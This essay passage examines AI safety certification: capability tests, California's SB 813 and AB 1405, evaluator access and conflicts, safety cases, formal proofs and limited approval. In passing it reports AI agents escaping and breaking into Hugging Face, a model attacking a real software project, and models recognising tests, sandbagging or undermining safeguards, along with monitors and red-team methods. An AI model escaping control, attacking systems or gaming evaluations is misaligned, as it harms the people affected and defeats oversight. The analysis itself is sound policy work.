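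This capability test determines which models get further scrutiny, so a low score means only that the model did not show enough hacking ability to qualify for it. The test doesn't measure whether the model would leak a customer's address. A power company that hears a model fell below the threshold can't tell how reassuring that is, because it doesn't know where the threshold lies or how often the test misses a capable model. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published benchmark of hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers prepare their models for the test.

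Liu's main objection is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, assess the models first, which would allow an independent check without publishing the benchmark. Government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

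The White House accord of 29 September is broader and less specific. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it at a meeting with Trump. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The auditor or evaluator could assess those practices without attacking any model.

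### California drops its liability shield

California came close to giving certificates legal force. Under the March 2025 version of the bill SB 813, the state's Attorney General would have appointed private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the claimant proves everything else. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

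Suppose the violent former husband gets his victim's address from the retailer's agent, finds her and injures her. She sues for $2 million and has an even chance of winning. Her claim would cost the retailer $1 million on average. The certificate would have removed nearly all of that cost, and she would have borne the loss if the certification was false.

In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee called the bill's legal protection for certified companies an "immunity shield". It argued that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies were qualified. The Attorney General would have had to appoint at least one certifier and could not have changed that certifier's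 plan for certifying systems. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry.

A later draft weakened the protection to a rebuttable presumption, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. To do that, she would have needed evidence about the retailer's testing, and the retailer would hold most of it.

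Neither protection is in the final version, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under one of the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If the audit lowered the customer's chance of winning before a jury from 50 to 40 per cent, it would save the retailer $200,000 on average, a fifth of what the original shield was worth, so the retailer would gain correspondingly less from finding a lenient assessor.

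It would also have less reason to hire any assessor. The law doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit before developing or operating an AI system, and nobody becomes liable solely for failing to follow one of its standards. A thorough audit might even help the other side if it records a weakness the retailer never repaired. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes SB 813 as the first such AI safety law in the nation and says it establishes independent evaluations. More precisely, the law creates a way to recognise evaluators whom companies may choose to hire.

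### What California will recognise

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency therefore judges the auditor and its methods in advance, and the auditor then judges the AI system. The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria is not an endorsement of any system.

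A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A team that spends two weeks trying to extract addresses from the retailer's agent is not conducting a covered audit, unless a state law makes that testing one of the necessary controls.

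Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law's rules. A customer could easily mistake this statement about the auditor's work for a claim about the agent. Auditors must also display their registration number in advertisements, which may make registration look like a mark of quality.

The signed version of SB 813 does not set how long an audit remains valid or which changes to a system would make it out of date, though the agency's criteria might. The March 2025 draft required each certifier's plan to specify how long a certificate would last and which technical updates would require a new one. The draft's shield applied only if the system was certified when the injury happened, so the retailer's change to its agent's permissions in May could have decided the customer's case.

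The law lists reasons for suspending an assessor, including conflicts of interest, poor records, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 draft, the Attorney General could also have dismissed a certifier if a system it had certified caused significant harm. That rule would have been harsh on a careful but unlucky assessor, but it would have given certifiers a direct stake in avoiding false certification. The final list covers standards and conduct, which are easier to judge fairly, though an assessor can satisfy them all and still use a test that finds nothing.

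### Insurance and private seals

A certificate without legal force can still be worth money. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could now give AI companies a substantial discount for passing a credible outside assessment.

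An insurer pays for failures, so it has more reason than most buyers to check how much a passed test lowers the risk. If a clean test halves the expected cost of leaks from $400,000 a year to $200,000, the insurer can afford a discount of up to $200,000. If it gives that discount for a test that rarely finds anything, it loses money. This incentive applies only to harms that lead to claims, so it depends on liability law. Under California's original shield, the retailer would have had much less liability to insure, and the insurer would have had less reason to care whether the certificate was right.

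Boilers are also easier to insure than AI models, because one boiler rarely causes another to explode, while a flaw in a popular model may affect every business that uses it on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that such discounts are difficult because AI risks are global and systemic. A thousand retailers might each have an acceptable certificate that relies on the same mistaken test of the same model.

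### Hassabis's call for certification

Hassabis would go much further. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, he called recent hacking by AI agents "early warning shots". The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) reports that he wanted a certification process "proportionate with the risks as we see it" that could change quickly with the technology. He thought the world would eventually need some sort of international standards body. He also said scientists do not fully agree on what the risks are or how big, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026).

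ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes the more detailed proposal Hassabis made in July for an American standards body under federal oversight. It would be modelled partly on FINRA, through which the US securities industry regulates its brokers. Developers of the most capable models would share them 30 days before release. The body would test for security, biological and other threats, and for how well the models resist attempts to get round their safeguards. Start-ups and academics with less capable models would not have to take part.

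Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first cooperate voluntarily. Once the assessment had been "shown to be effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. To show that, the standards body would need to know how often its tests catch models with known flaws and how often they reject acceptable ones. It would have to measure both rates again whenever it changed the tests, which Hassabis wants it to do regularly. It could run each new test on a collection of flawed models, but that collection would also become outdated as developers built models with new abilities and new ways of failing.

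Brinsa objects to the words "as we see it". Once developers need a certificate to release a model, the issuer decides which evidence counts and whose interpretation of it is official. If AISI or Anthropic had been the certifier, its interpretation of the lower attack rates in newer models would have become the official one. Brinsa wants the criteria published beforehand, because otherwise dynamic certification "becomes a polite term for private negotiation". Another reason to publish the criteria is that Hassabis's own company would be among those assessed.

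An American certificate would also have limited reach. ITPro notes that Hassabis gives foreign developers only one reason to submit, access to the US market, and that China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country. In Dublin, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued for legislation and criticised some in the industry for their "allergy" to regulation.

### What evaluators say their results mean

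The people who run the tests claim less for them than a safety certificate would imply. AISI describes its purpose as understanding the capabilities and effects of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. That does not include declaring systems safe. AISI also qualified its clean result on sabotage because the models might have recognised that they were being tested.

Private evaluators told NPR much the same. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, summed up the situation as "a mess" and said the variation grows as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators,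 thought nobody could say in general whether current evaluations were sufficient.

Some evaluations were not designed for safety decisions. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that parts of the field grew out of efforts to market new models by showing how well they code or do mathematics. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to her that many evaluations leave out how often a model writes insecure software and how much its answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it gains if clients find competitors' evaluations inadequate. Still, both gaps would matter to the retailer.

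These caveats tend not to reach the buyer. Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, but NPR found that these cards often give few details of how testers reached the results. A certifier would need those details to judge the likelihood ratio of a clean result.

### Who decides what evaluators see

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations without first giving the UK's AISI access, though similar American organisations did get access. AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times broke the story, which ITPro recounts in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

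Anthropic has not explained its decision. British officials saw it as a sign of growing protectionism among American technology companies. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* notes that every organisation with access to the model is in the United States for now, and the US government had temporarily restricted exports of the previous version in June. Brinsa therefore suggests that the choice may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Whatever the reason, AISI could not insist on examining the successor to Mythos 5, even though it had caught Mythos 5 attacking a real software project.

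The British government replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This cooperation is useful, but the developer still decides which models outsiders test. If a developer withheld the models that worried it most, the published clean results would cover only the models that worried it less. Nothing published shows that Anthropic did this, but a certifier would still have to allow for the possibility, because a list of passed tests doesn't show which models were never submitted.

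Developers also control how long a test lasts. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses models' biological capabilities, agreed to spend five business days on Astra before its release, according to NPR. It received four and narrowed its assessment. SecureBio had adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

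Suppose a team needs 20 working days on average to bring out a particular dangerous capability, and search times follow an exponential distribution. The team would miss the capability 82 per cent of the time in four days and 37 per cent of the time in twenty. If the model had a 50 per cent chance of having the capability before testing, a clean report would lower that chance to 45 per cent after four days or 27 per cent after twenty, although both reports could truthfully state that an independent team found nothing.

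Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. SB 813 does neither, so an organisation that California recognises will have no more right to see a model than AISI had.

### Who pays the evaluators

SB 813 lets developers pay their assessors at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a pass, but an assessor can still expect the developer to hire someone else next year if the findings are unwelcome.

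Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. They propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each major AI company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year. Assessors would also have to rotate between companies.

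The fund would make an assessor's next contract depend less on a favourable result. It would not by itself give assessors access to AI companies, and assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole. They can also depend on companies that pay them no fees. METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into the AI company Hugging Face, takes no payment from AI companies, but it said in one report that access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them.

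METR's critics also point to personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating their models. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave few people able to do the work.

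AB 1405 bars auditors from having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence or objectivity. It also bars them from seeking a job with a company while they audit it. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after the audit, but the official summary of the signed law includes no waiting period. An auditor who plans to apply to the company once the audit ends may therefore have a reason to be lenient.

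Giving evaluators more access can create new conflicts of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. This could give them much of the internal evidence that Seth and Sankarapu found outsiders lack. But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products, and NPR found that neither company's announcement addressed the possible conflict. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models instead, which would give reviewers a motive to be harsh rather than lenient.

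### The case for voluntary access

Defenders of the present arrangements can point to their results. AISI and CAISI found the flaws in OpenAI's safeguards and in ChatGPT Agent through access that no law required OpenAI to give. OpenAI also fixed ChatGPT Agent faster than a regulator with formal powers might have issued an order.

Developers may also be more open when a bad result can't block a release. If every weakness counted towards a formal refusal, they would have reason to call in lawyers before sharing a prototype. Outside tests can also provide reassurance as well as find flaws. Mallen told NPR that researchers have "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Stosz counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

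This is a strong argument for keeping voluntary access, but a much weaker one for certifying systems based on it. When the developer chooses the tester, pays the fee and sets the deadline, a confirmed flaw is still real, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety because each of those conditions can lower the tester's chance of finding a flaw. A legislature could require developers to give access for a minimum time and still keep the results advisory, which would preserve most of the informal cooperation. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' current disclosures are good but rest only on their goodwill, which he doesn't think is enough.

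## What certification could rest on besides testing

A certification body that can't rely on a passed red-team exercise alone could require a better test or ask for other kinds of evidence. It could also approve less than the applicant wanted, or stop issuing safety certificates for AI.

### Better tests

The most modest proposal is to keep certifying on tests but run them properly. The certifier would choose the testers, give them enough time, measure how many planted flaws they find, and keep some of the attacks secret. The best argument for this is that a test involves the real system. If the retailer's engineers all misunderstand how the database checks permissions, every document they write will repeat the mistake, but an attacker can still get in without knowing what they believed.

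Secret attacks also show whether a developer has tuned its system to published ones. Suppose the certifier uses 300 published attacks and 300 secret ones of similar difficulty, and six of the secret attacks succeed but none of the published ones do. If the agent resisted both sets equally well, the chance that all six successes would be secret attacks is about 1.5 per cent, so the retailer has probably tuned its agent to the published list.

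OpenAI began a trial of closer outside testing on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, and two organisations that build tools for examining models, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will investigate four questions, only some of which red teaming can answer: whether training rewarded models for undermining safeguards, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

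Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi approves of the four assessors, but points out that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

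Testers with full access may still miss an attack nobody has thought of, or a model may recognise the test. Defenders of testing can reply that the certificate should claim less. Even Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrow properties whose failure would do moderate harm. A certificate for the agent might read: "Two teams we chose attacked version 4.2 for 400 hours in March, through the chat window and the order notes. They had found nine of ten flaws planted in copies of the agent. They found no way to make version 4.2 reveal or change a stranger's records." An insurer could use that statement but would have to work out for itself what the result implies about the next twelve months.

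### Making developers state their assumptions

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulators should not let a developer use evaluation results as evidence of safety unless the developer lists the assumptions behind them and justifies each one to outside experts. They think developers should keep running evaluations.

Barnett and Thiergart are mainly concerned with tests for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators rarely ask a model to do the dangerous task itself. Instead they set safer proxy tasks, and if the model fails those, they infer that it lacks the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this inference is justified only if the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, if no model could do the dangerous task while failing the proxy, and if the evaluators got the model to perform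 as well as it can.

These assumptions are easier to justify when the threat is a human criminal. Experts may be able to list the routes that criminals would find, and a developer can give its testers a model without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. When the threat is a model acting on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to compare it with. The model might notice a route that people have missed, do the dangerous task without any of the skills the proxy tests, or fail on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone currently knows how to justify the assumptions in that case.

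Forecasts about future models need still more assumptions. A developer may plan to stop training when a model shows a precursor, an ability expected to appear before the dangerous one. The plan works only if the precursor appears early enough for a test to find it before the dangerous ability appears. Suppose a developer tests each time the computing power used in training doubles, at 1, 2 and 4 units. If the precursor appears at 2.1 units and the dangerous ability at 3.8, the test at 2 finds neither and the test at 4 finds both. To be sure of a warning, the developer would need the dangerous ability to take at least twice as much computing power as the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap between the two, or how large it will be.

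Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, a regulator could halt development if the evaluations showed unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions adequately. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". This might stop almost all work on the most capable models, since they say that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions.

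A later, more flexible proposal, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), recommends a "Validity Case". An institution would have to support its claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and give others an effective way to challenge and correct it. The evidence needed would depend on how severe errors would be, who would suffer them, whether they can be reversed and what the alternatives are. The model's developer would supply evidence about capabilities and known limitations, and the retailer would have to justify using the model with its own customers and database.

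For the retailer, declaring assumptions could be fairly easy. It might have to state that the developer can't replace the model without notice, and attach the contract. The certificate would then read: "We found no failure in testing. This supports the claim for twelve months only if the five attached assumptions hold." If one of them proved false, the certifier would know which part of the reasoning had failed and who had vouched for it.

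### Safety cases

A safety case puts such assumptions into a complete argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers now also write safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

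Suppose the retailer has added a permission check to its database. A short version of its safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open a stranger's records | The database compares every request with the customer's login, whatever the model asks for | Inspection of the code, and direct attempts to get round it | Does an older tool skip the check? |
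| A thief with a stolen password can't get an address | The agent asks for a code sent to the customer's phone | The March red-team exercise, with its results on planted flaws | Would the agent waive the code for a caller who seemed distressed? |
| The retailer would notice a leak | A monitor compares every reply with the customer list | A drill in which the monitor caught 48 of 50 fake leaks | Would it recognise an address in another language? |
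| The case still describes the agent | The contract forbids unannounced changes to the model | The contract and the version log | Who checks after an urgent repair? |

The red-team exercise supports only the second row of the table. Even if the exercise missed an attack, a thief who used it would still face the database check, and the monitor might catch the leak. The table also shows where the argument is weak. For example, the monitor's 48 catches are no evidence that it would catch addresses written in Turkish.

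To turn such a table into a single confidence figure, someone has to invent a figure for each claim. If the retailer says it is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false is about 19 per cent if errors in the claims are independent, and could be as high as 20 per cent if they are not. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. The methods' proponents usually offered an illustrative example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

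### Nimrod and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that an engineer who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. Leveson wants safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013), who led the official inquiry, attributes the fire in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Business & Human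 Rights Resource Centre). The document took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce (*Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books), but it missed the main dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they wrote the safety case to fit that assumption.

Both sides cite the Nimrod inquiry. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the inquiry named safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and blamed them for a "culture of paper safety". But the inquiry also found that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. That finding is only partly reassuring, because the actual safety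 case had an independent adviser and still went unchallenged until the aircraft caught fire.

Defenders of safety cases concede some of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, replied to Leveson's argument in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a system-safety mailing list. He asked why the people who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in both kinds of proceeding. Ladkin's question suggests that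 the bias can affect any assessor, so it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to trust one.

A certifier could measure how well reviewers catch false statements by inserting, for example, ten plausible ones into a practice safety case and counting how many the reviewers find.

### OpenAI's proposal

In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI writes that it should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

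Once a team has written its safety case, a colleague writes a dissent, looking for flaws in it and estimating the risk separately, and the team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

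This gives someone the job of attacking the argument, as Leveson would want. But the dissenter works for the same company and may depend on the same managers for promotion. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, so they would not produce a case for the retailer's agent. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as a process the company had introduced.

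Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the safety cases AI researchers have sketched so far. In established industries, engineers start the safety case early in development and keep it up to date until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly concern the decision to deploy, and conclude that a model is safe because the developer couldn't find a problem. One published sketch cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. A safety case of that kind would be a more elaborate version of the inference from a clean test to a safe system.

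If the retailer's case went further, its certificate might read: "We examined the argument of 3 March, and a reviewer we appointed tried to refute it. We accept it for version 4.2 of the agent. The retailer must resolve the two remaining doubts by June."

### Assurance of design and process

Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Bird-strike tests matter, but they are one of many steps in that process.

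The aviation software standard DO-178C shows what certification can require besides testing. It sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, the developer must meet 71 objectives, and for many of them someone other than the author must check the work. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement, which exposes code with no stated purpose.

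Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the retailer's software should open a record only if the customer has logged in and the record is hers. If a tester tried only the case where both conditions are true and the case where both are false, the software would pass even if it never checked ownership. The standard's method requires three tests here: both conditions true, only the login missing, and only the ownership missing.

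Computer security specialists turned to design after a long disappointment with testing. In the early 1970s, US military "tiger teams" broke into one system after another. The suppliers repaired the holes, and the next team found new ones. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, became a leading critic of this cycle of "penetrate and patch". A team's failure to get in did not show that a better team would fail, and each repair could introduce a new flaw. In a 1972 report for the Air Force, James Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use protected data. Nobody should be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it should be small enough to analyse completely.

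The US Department of Defense built these ideas into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book. The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for a verified design. To earn an A1, a supplier had to write a mathematical model of its security policy and show that the system's top-level specification was consistent with it. The Orange Book also required testing, to look for flaws that had survived the design work. For division A, each tester had to spend at least fifty hours working on the system.

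Evaluations under the scheme were slow and expensive, so a product could be out of date by the time it was graded. Very few products reached A1. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 in 1995, but only for a computer with no network connection, which is not how most offices used it.

AI systems are harder than aviation software to certify by inspecting how they were developed. Engineers can trace a line of aviation software to the requirement behind it, but nobody wrote a language model's weights to meet a requirement. A certifier can inspect how a company chose its training data and who approved the training run, and still not know how the model will respond to someone determined to misuse it.

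Supporters can reply that the retailer's engineers did write the software around the model. They can build the database check as a reference monitor that gets the customer's identity from her login and ignores any claims in the model's output. The certificate would read: "Every request for a customer record passes through a permission check, which the retailer designed, reviewed and tested to the attached standard. We have not assessed the model." A customer could rely on that even if someone manipulated the model, though the model might still give her false information about her own order.

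### Mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes going from careful design to proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a proof that others can check. In simplified form, the proof would establish that

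P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

where ε is the risk that society has agreed to tolerate. A proof of this kind covers every input in the model, including attacks that nobody has tried. It would also hold however well the AI system recognised tests, provided that the proof allowed for anything the system might do.

The retailer can apply the idea on a small scale. The world model describes the login system, the permission check and the database. The specification requires that the database release a record only if it belongs to the logged-in customer. The engineers assume that the language model may send any request in any order, and prove that the check refuses every request that breaks the rule. The proof doesn't require them to understand the language model, and it is much stronger evidence than 300 clean attempts or even 300 million.

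But the proof doesn't cover a thief who has the customer's password, because the specification counts anyone with the password as the customer. It also doesn't cover an address that the agent learns from another customer's delivery note. To prove that no customer comes to harm, the engineers would need a model of what people do with information and a definition of harm that a computer could apply.

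Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and someone still has to show that the symbols match the physical world. He doubts that anyone will soon have models or measurements of people and living cells accurate enough to prove anything useful about the gravest threats. In 2018, for example, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that let a program read secrets by timing the processor's operations. A proof that ignored timing could be mathematically correct even if the computer it described leaked passwords.

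Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world. They suggest that a model can represent its own uncertainty, that AI systems could help people write and check the model, and that a monitor could switch the system to a safer mode when events depart from the model's predictions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a research programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple initially led. Their argument is most convincing for engineered systems such as power grids, which people can already model well, and less convincing for a chatbot that anyone can use to discuss any subject.

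Proofs now take much less human work. The 2009 proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, and newer models may well do better. These results concern ordinary programs, and they don't show that a specification is the right one. If the retailer's engineers specified that the agent must not change a stranger's record but forgot to forbid reading it, a system that gave out strangers' addresses could still pass the proof check.

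The agent's certificate would read: "If the hardware and login system behave as the attached model describes, the database will release a record only to someone who has logged in as its owner." The certifier should have someone other than the retailer review the model and the rule, but anyone with the right software could check the proof.

### Approval for a limited use

A certifier can reduce the damage a system could do instead of seeking more certainty about it. The certifier might approve the system for a few customers, with few permissions, and withdraw approval at the first serious failure.

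*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use inside the company of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A pass on the earlier tests would have been misleading, but restricting access limited the consequences of the failures.

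Such an approval depends on how quickly someone notices a failure and acts. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the attack with the new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It also reports a real escape in September, which the monitors flagged within 15 minutes. The September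 case is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the July attack looked like when it ran the replay.

The retailer can estimate the damage before withdrawal. Let *m* be the chance that someone notices any one leak. On average, 1/*m* leaks occur up to and including the first one that anybody notices. If the agent leaks at rate *p* per conversation, handles *q* conversations a day and keeps running for *D* days after the discovery, the expected total is

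1/*m* + *pqD*

Suppose *p* is one in 10,000, the retailer notices half of all leaks, and switching the agent off takes a day. With 20,000 conversations a day, the retailer should expect four leaks, two by the time it discovers the problem and two more during the delay. If it launches the agent to one customer in a hundred, it should expect only 0.02 leaks during the delay. Discovery would then take about 100 days instead of one, but the retailer should still expect two leaks by that point, and it needs a better monitor to reduce them.

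As the formula shows, this approach is weak for harms that nobody can undo. A company can correct two mistaken refunds, but if it leaks two addresses, one could belong to a customer whose violent former husband is looking for her. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft its preparedness framework, argues that releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge is no longer good enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that AI laboratories need to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy.

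Defenders can reply that limited approval can set different rules for different actions. The retailer's certificate could read: "Approved until 30 June for up to 200 conversations a day. The agent may issue refunds of up to £50 on its own. It may not display addresses, and each change of address takes effect after 24 hours if the customer has confirmed it. The retailer must report any wrongful disclosure within a day, and one confirmed case ends this approval."

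### Refusing to certify

Some critics oppose safety certificates for AI because people may drop other precautions once they have one. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "provided a false sense of security", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Without it, someone might have examined the fuel pipes more closely.

Suppose 20 per cent of agents like the retailer's are unsafe, but only 10 per cent of those that pass certification are. An unsafe agent would leak 100 addresses a year unsupervised. Without a certificate, the retailer has an employee approve each reply, which prevents 90 per cent of the leaks, so the expected number is 0.2 × 10, or two a year. With a certificate, the retailer no longer has an employee check the replies, and the expected number is 0.1 × 100, or ten a year. Certified agents are safer on average, but certification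 leads to five times as many leaks.

In general, a certificate does more harm than good if it increases people's exposure to a system by a larger factor than it reduces the chance that the system is unsafe. Here it halved the chance and multiplied the exposure by ten. AI certificates are too new for anyone to have measured how much less careful their holders become.

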